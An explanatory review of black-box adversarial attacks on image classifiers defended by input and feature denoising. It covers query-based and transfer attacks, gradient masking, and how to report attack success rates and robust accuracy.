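# Measuring black-box attacks on image classifiers defended by denoising: success rates, query budgets and how to report them

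## How an attacker with only query access finds adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. The network computes a score for every label and predicts the one with the highest score. Research on attacks mostly uses two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet contains more than a million larger photographs, and its standard test has 1,000 classes.

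An adversarial example is an image deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, though a person would hardly notice the difference. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines the term exactly. Let the image x be a list of colour values between 0 and 1, let f₁(x), …, f_K(x) be the scores for the K classes, and let y be the correct class. An image x̂ is an adversarial example for x if some class other than y has the highest score for x̂, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, and every value in x̂ is between 0 and 1. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation limit.

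The ℓ∞ norm of a change to an image is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The two limits allow quite different images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. The usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which rules out that change but lets the attacker alter a few pixels by much more than 8/255.

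*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses the limits 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. Papers on query attacks have often allowed more on ImageNet, commonly 0.05 (nearly 13/255), and success at that limit is weak evidence of what would happen at 4/255. These limits are also a simplification, since real attackers need not respect any norm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends them because a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

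An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is strictly harder. The distinction matters somewhat on ImageNet, where many classes are similar. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that labelling a German shepherd a "Doberman" may not be a meaningful error, and they used targeted attacks on ImageNet for that reason.

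### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send images and read the outputs. Each image and its output count as one query. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies query attacks by the output available to the attacker. Score-based attacks use the class scores, while decision-based attacks have only the predicted label. Some services fall between these cases and return scores for only the top few classes.

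A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker owns and can inspect, then presents the finished image to the target. This can work because networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

A white-box attacker usually starts from a loss, a single number that measures how far the attack still has to go. A common choice for untargeted attacks is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others:

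L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum over all classes k other than y.

The margin is positive while the classifier is right, and the image is adversarial once the margin drops below zero. The gradient of L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value increases. The attacker takes a small step in the opposite direction, clips the result to stay within the perturbation limit, and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

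An attacker without the network's weights cannot calculate the gradient but can estimate it from queries. The obvious method is to change one colour value at a time and measure how the loss changes. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) calculated that this would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries to estimate a single gradient for an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels. Their alternative, natural evolution strategies (NES), changes all the values at once by random amounts.

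At each step the attacker draws n patterns of random noise, δ₁ to δₙ, each as large as the image. The attacker scales them down by a small factor σ, adds each one to the current image x, and sends the n noisy copies to the classifier. From the scores the attacker computes the loss of each copy, then averages the noise patterns with those losses as weights:

g = (1/(σn)) · [δ₁ L(x + σδ₁) + δ₂ L(x + σδ₂) + … + δₙ L(x + σδₙ)]

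The patterns come in mirrored pairs, so that for every δ the list also contains −δ. The two terms of a pair then combine into δ · [L(x + σδ) − L(x − σδ)], and only the difference between the two losses counts. Suppose the margin is 0.412 on one side and 0.408 on the other. The loss rises along δ, so the pair pushes g in that direction. If both sides give 0.410, the pair contributes nothing. With g in hand the attacker updates the image as in PGD,

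x_new = clip(x − η · sign(g)),

where sign(g) keeps only the plus or minus for each colour value, η is the step size, and the clipping returns every value to within ε of the original.

Steps are a poor unit for comparing attacks because the number of queries per step varies. Each of the n noisy copies in the formula requires one query, so a query budget Q, the most queries the attacker may make for one image, allows Q/n steps. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and n to 50, so 10,000 queries allow 200 steps. In their text, n includes the mirrored copies, but their pseudocode draws n patterns and queries both mirrored copies for each, which takes 2n queries per step and halves the number of steps. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives as the standard estimator a one-sided variant, which compares m noisy copies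 with the unperturbed image and so needs m + 1 outputs per step.

The estimate is crude because 25 mirrored pairs capture the slope along only 25 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The attack works only because many rough steps add up. Larger images tend to need more queries. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the work, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) ran targeted attacks on one network per dataset and needed an average of 4,910 queries for CIFAR-10 and 24,780 for ImageNet.

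Poorer feedback raises the price much further. In 2018 the same group attacked one ImageNet network under three kinds of access, always with a target class and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05:

| What each query returns | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

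The last figure is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000, but that difference in sample size does not explain a gap of more than two hundredfold. Part of the gap arises because the attacker sees no scores and has to estimate one for each candidate image, by adding random noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the target label appears. Each gradient estimate uses 50 candidates, so it takes 2,500 queries.

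Other decision-based attacks avoid the problem by starting from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from such an image, for example pure noise, and takes small random steps that bring it closer to the original. It keeps a step only if the label stays wrong.

### Random search

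Score-based attacks can also work without estimating the gradient. In random search, the attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the loss falls. Much of the later evidence relies on Andriushchenko and colleagues' version, Square Attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it works as follows.

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe every colour channel goes up by ε or down by ε, at random. One query gives the starting loss.
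2. The attacker picks a square patch at a random position and, for each colour channel, shifts the whole patch to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image.
3. One query gives the new loss. If it is lower than the best so far, the patch stays. If not, the attacker restores the previous image.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the label is wrong or the budget runs out.

Each attempt uses one query, whereas a step of NES uses 50 or 100. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or 50 pixels on a side in an image 224 pixels wide. Over a run of 10,000 queries, the area halves eight times, and the last squares are 3 pixels on a side. The ℓ2 version has the same accept-or-reject rule, but the total length of the change is fixed, so each attempt moves some of that length from one patch to another.

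The shape of the patch strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network, ResNet-50, at a limit of 0.05. The attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels, with an independent sign for every value, and 73 when it changed square patches with one sign per colour channel. They suggest this is because convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a square patch fills as many of those filters as possible. Bandits, a strong gradient-estimation attack, needed 727 queries on average on the same network under the same limit. On VGG-16, the square-patch attack needed a median of one query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

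These figures are for undefended networks and should not be applied to defended ones. NES depends on the size of small differences in the loss, whereas random search uses only whether the loss went down. Javeri and colleagues built a defence against both that keeps the top label but alters the returned scores, so that estimated gradients point the wrong way and random search accepts bad changes and rejects good ones.

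### Help from a surrogate model

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describes hybrid attacks that combine a surrogate with queries to the target. In the simplest form, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting image to the target. If the target still labels it correctly, the attacker starts the query search from that image instead of the original, because it may already be close to one that the target misclassifies.

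The surrogate can also guide the search. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, which requires no queries to the target, and chooses random changes in directions close to it. If the two models respond to similar changes, a larger share of the queries will lower the loss. In turn, the attacker can use the target's answers to retrain the surrogate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained surrogates using only a small set of starting images and the labels that the target returned. With 800 queries, they prepared attacks on handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial images, respectively.

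The success of a transfer attack depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested LGV, a strong transfer attack, on ImageNet. Its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Using surrogates with similar training recovered an average of 6.49 percentage points. An attack that fails with one surrogate may therefore succeed with another.

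### Why defended models face query attacks

One reason to test defences with queries is that outsiders use commercial services this way. NIST likens black-box access to public cloud providers' prediction services, which return answers and reveal nothing about training. These services charge for queries. Ilyas and colleagues cite one that in 2018 charged $2.40 per thousand after the first 2,500, or about $2,400 for a million. However, Brendel and colleagues regard scores as rarely available in practice, which makes the efficient score-based attacks less realistic. Attackers may also not use optimisation. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the adversarial images that researchers found came from cropping, masking and blurring.

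The stronger reason, at least for research, is gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. PGD then fails, and the model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on this effect. Using gradient attacks modified to get around it, they broke six completely and one partially. A denoiser in front of the classifier can also mask gradients if it contains an operation without a usable derivative. A query attacker doesn't need derivatives, because they compute the loss from the output of the whole system, including the denoiser.

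Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes, attacking it under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5. After one run of PGD, with full access to the network, the classifier was still right on 69.2% of the test images. A hundred restarts lowered that to 36.0%. Square Attack, with 10,000 queries per image and no access to the network's internals, lowered it to 2.4%. A black-box attacker has less information than a white-box attacker, so a higher success rate for the black-box attack is strong evidence of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues' standard test runs Square Attack last, on the images that three white-box attacks have failed to break.

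The choice of query attack also matters. On the same digit classifier and with the same budget, Bandits left 32.4% of the images correctly classified, while SimBA left 75.8% and SignHunter left 94.9%. Testing with SignHunter alone would have made the model look nearly unbreakable. Gradient estimation is also vulnerable to some forms of masking. If the scores are flat around the image, both sides of every NES pair return the same loss and the estimate is zero. Square Attack can cross such a plateau because it makes changes as large as the limit allows. Randomness in the model is harder to get around, since the same image may receive a different score each time. Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail.

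## What denoising defences do, in the image and inside the network

Denoising can refer to two different defences. Input denoising cleans the image before the classifier receives it, and can be added to almost any trained network. Feature denoising puts filters between the network's layers and trains the network with them in place. The literature sometimes confuses the two. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025), for example, lists feature denoising networks among the methods that clean an input before classification. The distinction affects testing because a tester can measure an input denoiser's contribution by switching it off, but has to train a second network without the feature filters to measure theirs.

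### Cleaning the image with JPEG

JPEG, the common file format for photographs, was an obvious candidate for input denoising because it already discards detail that people hardly notice. The encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Finer patterns generally have larger steps, so many round to zero and disappear from the decoded image.

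Suppose the step is 20 and a pattern has strength 44. Dividing gives 2.2, which rounds to 2, and the decoder restores a strength of 40. If an attacker raises the strength to 48, the result is 2.4, which also rounds to 2, so the change disappears. At 52, the result is 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the decoder restores 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 20. Compression can therefore erase a small perturbation and let a slightly larger one through.

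In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked an ImageNet network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. At ε = 1/255 the attack cut accuracy from 58% to 23%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 48%. At ε = 10/255 compression raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%. To check whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped, they took the changes JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image instead. At ε = 1/255 accuracy fell to 7%, so the repair depends on where JPEG makes its changes. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the benefit to the loss of fine detail.

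Later defences built on the idea. *Shield* (2018) describes a system that retrains networks on compressed images, combines several of these networks, and compresses different regions of each picture at random levels. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested JPEG and other ways of altering the input on ImageNet. Two of the alternatives worked especially well, and Guo and colleagues attributed this to randomness and non-differentiable operations, which also mask gradients.

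JPEG has the same weakness, because rounding has no useful derivative. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how much of its apparent protection remains under an attack designed for it, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With JPEG applied first, the model classified 70.30% of clean images correctly. A ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 that ignored the compression left accuracy at 65.68%. Accuracy dropped to 5.19% when they ran the attack through the real JPEG step but took gradients from a small network trained to imitate it. With 400 steps and a smooth approximation of JPEG, accuracy was 0.26% on a sample of 5,000 images. Räber and colleagues label the attack that ignores JPEG "black-box", although it can use the classifier's gradients and, unlike a query attack, does not use the defended system's outputs.

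### A denoiser trained on the classifier's own features

JPEG applies the same fixed procedure to every classifier, whereas a neural network can learn from examples how to remove adversarial perturbations. The network is usually trained to turn an attacked image x* into a cleaned image x̂ that differs as little as possible, pixel by pixel, from the original x. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that this training can reduce the noise without helping the classifier. On one set of ImageNet pictures, where the attack could change each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255, their denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel noise, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, and near the output it was almost as large as it was without denoising.

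Their solution was to change the training loss. The high-level representation guided denoiser minimises

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where f_l(x) stands for the values that the classifier computes at a layer l near its output, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Liao and colleagues used either the last convolutional layer or the class scores. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and only the denoiser learns. Neither version needs the correct labels. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also describes a variant that does need them, because it trains the denoiser directly on the classification loss.

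The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to coarse features, then expands it again, with side connections that carry fine detail across. It estimates the noise and subtracts it from the attacked image. Liao and colleagues trained it on 210,000 attacked versions of 30,000 ImageNet pictures. The version guided by class scores raised accuracy on the set described above from 14.4% to 69.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. On attacked images made with a network not used in training, accuracy at the same limit rose from 41.0% to 72.2%.

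The cleaned images, however, contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, so "denoising" is a loose description. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation and added a new one that pushed the classifier back towards the correct class.

An entry based on the guided denoiser came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition that Google Brain organised. Its high accuracies depended on attacks that ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even their "white-box" attacks used only the classifier's gradients. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which they could do because the denoiser is itself a differentiable network. At a limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. They also argue that resistance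 to attackers who are unaware of a defence has little practical value, because any serious attacker would consider that one might be in place. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the guided denoiser as making a classifier more robust to white-box attacks.

Other input denoisers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

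### Filters between the layers

Each layer of a convolutional network turns its input into feature maps, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears at each position. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares the maps that a ResNet-50 produced for clean and attacked images. The large values sat mostly on the object in clean images but also spread across the background in attacked ones. The evidence is visual, and Xie and colleagues found this noise difficult to measure because adding a filter and retraining tends to change the scale of all the features.

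They inserted "denoising blocks" at several points in the network. Each block has a filter, a 1×1 convolution and a residual connection. The best filter was non-local means, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over the whole map:

y_i = (1/C(x)) · Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

Here x_i is the list of features at position i, with one number per channel, and the sum runs over all positions j. The function f sets the weight of each position, and C(x) normalises the result. In the version that Xie and colleagues call Gaussian,

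f(x_i, x_j) = exp(θ(x_i) · φ(x_j) / √d),

where d is the number of channels, θ and φ are learned linear maps, and C(x) is the sum of all the weights. Positions whose features match those at i get large weights. A real pattern tends to recur at many positions and survives the averaging, while an isolated false value shrinks.

A small example uses a feature map with two channels and four positions, and omits θ and φ. Two positions hold (2, 0) and one holds (0, 2). The fourth should also hold (2, 0), but an attack has raised its second number to 0.6. When the filter processes the fourth position, it gives a weight of 0.29 to each of the (2, 0) positions, 0.38 to the fourth position itself and 0.04 to the (0, 2) position. The new features are (1.92, 0.31), so the filter has roughly halved the false value while barely changing the real one.

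Averaging also blurs real detail, so the block combines the filtered features with the original ones:

z_i = x_i + W y_i

The matrix W is the 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels using the same learned weights at every position. Adding x_i is the residual connection, which lets the original signal pass through. Training adjusts W, and so determines how much the filtered features contribute to the output.

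The denoising block's residual connection and 1×1 convolution do not remove noise, but the block did not work when either was left out. Xie and colleagues found that training failed without the residual connection. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under a ten-step white-box attack fell from 55.7% to 52.1%, slightly below the 52.5% of the same network with no denoising blocks.

### How much the filters added to adversarial training

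Xie and colleagues trained all the networks in these comparisons adversarially. For each batch, they altered the images with a 30-step PGD attack, within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/256, and trained the network only on the altered images. Their main network, ResNet-152, took about 52 hours to train on 128 GPUs even without denoising blocks.

For the white-box test, they attacked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at the same limit, about four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. Each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, and an image counted as correct if the network still gave the true label. The attacker could compute gradients through the blocks. With 10 attack steps, the network without blocks kept 52.5% accuracy and the network with four blocks kept 55.7%. With 2,000 steps, they kept 39.2% and 42.6%. The advantage persisted with 200 times as many steps, which is good evidence that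 the blocks did more than slow PGD down, though gradient attacks alone cannot rule out gradient masking.

The paper's headline comparison is 55.7% against 27.9% for the best earlier defence, a gap of 27.8 points. The network without denoising blocks had already reached 52.5%, so the blocks added only 3.2 points. The other 24.6 came from a different architecture and a more effective form of adversarial training. A reader who saw only the two headline figures would credit the blocks with almost nine times their measured effect. Any claim about denoising therefore needs a control with the same network and adversarial training but no denoiser.

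Denoising blocks also add layers and parameters, which might help by themselves. To test this, Xie and colleagues tried "null" blocks, which kept the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but had no filter, and, separately, four ordinary residual blocks. In white-box tests of up to 100 steps, every kind of filter did better than either alternative, including simple 3×3 mean and median filters, which suggests that the filtering itself was useful.

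Denoising also raised the network's accuracy on clean images from 62.32% to 65.30%. If every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly beforehand, the ten-step attack broke 15.8% of the images that the plain network had right and 14.7% of those that the denoising network had right, a difference of only 1.1 points. With 2,000 steps, the shares were 37.1% and 34.8%. By this measure, a good part of the robustness gain came from better image classification in general.

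### The black-box test and the all-or-nothing rule

For their black-box test, Xie and colleagues used the five best attack programs from the 2017 competition and doubled the limit to 32/256. They scored the networks by an all-or-nothing rule, which counts an image as correct only if the network correctly labels every attacker's version of it. This is much harsher than averaging. If each of five attacks fools a network on 10% of the images, its average accuracy is 90%, but its all-or-nothing accuracy can be as low as 50% if the attacks succeed on different images.

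| Network | Accuracy against all five attackers |
|---|---|
| Guided denoiser, winner of the 2017 competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 43.1% |
| The same with four null blocks | 44.1% |
| The same with four Gaussian non-local blocks | 46.4% |
| The same with non-local blocks throughout | 49.5% |

Two of the five attackers caused most of the guided denoiser's collapse. Against the other three, it scored 13.4%. The higher perturbation limit may also have hurt it, since Liao and colleagues had trained their competition entry on perturbations half that size.

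Among the adversarially trained networks, four non-local blocks added 3.3 points. Null blocks, which have no filter, added 1.0, so the filter accounts for the other 2.3. Blocks with mean, median or bilateral filters, which average only nearby positions, scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no better in practice than null blocks, although they did better in the white-box test. The network that scored 49.5% has a denoising block after every residual block. Some of its additional gain may come from its greater size, and the filter's contribution is unclear because Xie and colleagues did not train a matching network with null blocks throughout.

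Their entry in the 2018 competition used a larger network, again with non-local blocks throughout. It faced 48 unknown attackers on a secret set of images, under the same limit and all-or-nothing rule. It classified 50.6% of the images correctly, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up, and no other team reached 10%. The complete system was strong against those attacks, but its lead of almost ten points does not measure the value of denoising, because the teams designed their systems separately and there was no common control.

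None of these black-box results, including the figures of 46.4% and 49.5%, measures how many queries an attack needs. The attack programs prepared their images in advance without querying the network under test, which only labelled the finished images. These were transfer attacks, which can fail just because the target differs from the surrogates. An attacker who can query the target adapts each new image to its previous outputs, and may succeed where every prepared image fails. Later work tested query attacks on these networks.

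### Controls in later work

Not all later studies have included the necessary control. In *First line of defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) redesigned a network's first layer to filter out adversarial noise, using larger convolution filters, more of them, and a pooling step. They compared CIFAR-10 networks with and without the new layer, all without adversarial training. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, the suite of attacks that Croce and colleagues use as their standard test. At the small limit of 1/255, the new layer raised a ResNet-20's accuracy from 12.41% to 55.14%.

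On ImageNet the filter alone gave no robustness, so Suresh and colleagues added adversarial training and reached 52.95%. They compared this with 24.32% for an adversarially trained network from another paper. They did not compare it with an adversarially trained network of their own without the filter, so the difference of almost 29 points could come from the filter, the training or both.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) did include such a control for an input denoiser. The defence adds random noise to the image and then smooths it repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels but preserves sharp edges. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network scored 64.40% under AutoAttack, and the same kind of network trained with the defence in place scored 73.08%. The defended network scored 70.9% under a version of the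 attack that averages over the random noise, which reduced the gain from 8.7 points to 6.5.

The filter seems to have helped little without the noise. In a separate test on networks without adversarial training, an ℓ∞ attack left accuracy at 0.2% with no defence, 1.0% with the filter alone, 25.5% with noise alone and 36.5% with both. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking by the filter explains part of the benefit they saw at larger perturbation limits.

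Input denoising can make a robust classifier less accurate. Räber and colleagues put a learned image compressor in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for all of them. They added the compressor to networks that were already trained, whereas Stalder and colleagues trained theirs on filtered images. This difference may explain why the two studies got opposite results.

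Feature denoising is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. Lin and colleagues used it this way on CIFAR-10, with filters in the first two layers of a small network, but their results are unreliable. Their undefended network had 86.34% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.12% under APGD, an improved form of PGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under a properly run AutoAttack cannot be far higher than under APGD alone.

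*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight newer methods, each against the same adversarially trained network without it. The paper cites Xie and colleagues' block as an example of a module that fits into different networks, but leaves it out of the comparison. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.28% with no module and 47.28% with the best module, the paper's own. That gain of 3.0 points is close to what Xie and colleagues measured on ImageNet eight years earlier, though with a different attack and limit.

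Even with the right control, the apparent value of a filter can depend on the attack used to test it. Two of the modules raised accuracy under 20-step PGD, to 50.02% and 51.30% from the plain network's 49.12%, but lowered it under AutoAttack, to 43.40% and 43.65%. The best module's advantage was also much larger under PGD, at 9.5 points, than under AutoAttack.

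## Attack success rate: what counts as a success, and out of how many images

Studies of defences usually report accuracy under attack, whereas studies of query attacks usually report the attack success rate. Both figures can come from the same experiment, but they divide by different numbers of images. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, give a formula for each. Suppose a test set has N images, the classifier labels M of them correctly, and an untargeted attack then makes it mislabel S of those M. Then

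attack success rate = S / M.

Images that the classifier already got wrong are left out of both the number of successes and the total number of images. Suya and colleagues found that the black-box attacks they surveyed also assume that the classifier gets the original image right.

To count as a success, an attack must also stay within two limits. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, count an image as a success only if the attack finds an adversarial example within both the perturbation limit ε and the query budget Q. The limits matter most for decision-based attacks that start from an image the classifier already mislabels, because these attacks must shrink the perturbation below ε before the queries run out. HopSkipJump, one such attack, had a success rate of 64.0% with 5,000 queries and 99.6% with 20,000 on an undefended ImageNet network.

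The perturbation limit can differ just as much between papers. Byun and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit of 5.0 on ImageNet, while *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used 16.37. Spread evenly over an image 224 pixels wide, a perturbation of 5.0 changes each colour value by about 3.3 levels out of 255. Spread over Yang and colleagues' 299-pixel-wide images, 16.37 changes each value by about 8 levels.

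The ranking of defences also depends on ε, the limit on how much an attack may change the image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε around the values that RobustBench uses, and all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. Without a limit, the success rate is meaningless, because an attack that may change the image freely will always succeed eventually. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change in that case.

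The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, Huang and Zhang (2019) ran AutoZOOM, a score-based attack, on an undefended ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03125 and up to 50,000 queries. It succeeded on 94.18% of images when any wrong label counted as a success, and on 25.80% when the label had to be "tench" (a fish).

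### From success rate to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. After the attack, M − S of the N images remain correct, so

robust accuracy = (M − S)/N = (M/N) × (1 − S/M) = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

where clean accuracy is the share M/N that the classifier gets right without an attack.

The conversion requires both figures to come from the same images and the same untargeted attack. A targeted attack can fail to produce its chosen label and still cause a misclassification, so subtracting its success rate from 1 does not give the share of images still classified correctly. Dong and colleagues also calculate the targeted success rate over all N images.

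An image that the classifier mislabeled before the attack must still count as an error afterward. Under Dong and colleagues' formula for accuracy, an attack that happened to make the classifier label such an image correctly would raise the measured accuracy. Croce and colleagues avoid this by counting an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change, including no change. No attack can try every allowed change, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower it.

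A defence that reduces clean accuracy can look better on one measure and worse on the other. The following figures are invented, for a test set of 1,000 images:

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 950 | 800 |
| Broken by the attack | 475 | 336 |
| Still correct | 475 | 464 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 42% |
| Robust accuracy | 47.5% | 46.4% |

The attack success rate fell by 8 points, yet the defended network classifies fewer images correctly under attack, and far fewer without an attack. A defence can even lower the success rate without protecting any images. Suppose its only effect is to make the classifier mislabel 150 images that the attack would have broken anyway. The attack now breaks 325 of 800 images instead of 475 of 950, so its success rate drops from 50% to 40.6%, but robust accuracy stays at 47.5%.

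A denoiser can lower an attack's success rate and still leave the network with lower accuracy under attack, because denoisers often remove useful detail. Dong and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 92.6% for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 80.9% for one with JPEG compression. If an attack succeeded on half of the images that the undefended network classified correctly, that network would still classify 46.3% of the test set correctly. The JPEG network would do as well only if the same attack's success rate on it were 42.8% or lower. A success rate of 45% would look like an improvement, but the JPEG network would classify only 44.5% of the test set correctly.

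Feature denoising on ImageNet instead raised clean accuracy. If a paper reports clean accuracy on the attacked images along with either measure, readers can calculate the other.

### Which images enter the test

Some images are much easier to attack than others, so the choice of images can affect a result as much as the choice of attack. Yang and colleagues tested SimBA++, a score-based attack that also uses a surrogate model, on two sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. One set came from an earlier paper. They drew the other at random from the images that Inception-V3, one of the target networks, labelled correctly. With the same perturbation limit and query budget, the attack on Inception-V3 needed an average of 295.7 queries on the first set and 183.0 on the second.

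The success rates, 99.2% and 99.7%, barely reflected this difference. The first set was also harder to attack on the other four networks, taking 68% to 71% more queries than the second. Yang and colleagues' improved attack, LeBA, needed 243.8 queries on the first set, 18% fewer than SimBA++, while switching SimBA++ from the first set to the second cut its queries by 38%. Comparing LeBA on the first set with SimBA++ on the second would therefore make the better attack look worse. Yang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, which reduces the effect of the attack's random choices but not the effect of which images were chosen.

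Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same problem in transfer attacks. They prepared adversarial examples on each of seven ImageNet networks and tested them on the other six. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 source images each and compared the transfer success rates. The highest and lowest rates for the same pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points.

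That range compares the highest of 10,000 draws with the lowest, so it overstates how much a typical draw varies. For a success rate near 50%, chance alone would produce a range of about 12 points, and 95% of the draws would fall within about 3 points of the average. Selecting 1,000 images at random is therefore reasonably safe. It is riskier to use a set that someone selected by a rule, or to reuse one from a paper that does not state its selection rule.

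Ozbulak and colleagues also found that the ratio of the classifier's second-highest probability to its highest helps to identify easy images in advance. When the two probabilities were close, an image's adversarial examples tended to transfer to more networks and to need smaller changes. Removing the images with the highest and lowest ratios narrowed the range from 12.5 to 7.6 points, but the steadier results no longer represent the full test set.

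If a defended and an undefended network are each tested on the images they label correctly, their success rates refer to different sets of images. Any fragile images that the defended network mislabels before the attack are left out of its set, which makes the defence look stronger. Testing both networks on the images that both label correctly removes this advantage, but it favours clear, easily recognised pictures. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images that all seven of their networks labelled correctly, which left 19,025, or 38% of the ImageNet validation set. A common set is suitable for comparing success rates, but robust accuracy must be measured on the full random sample.

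### How many images are enough

A success rate measured on a sample has a margin of error. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

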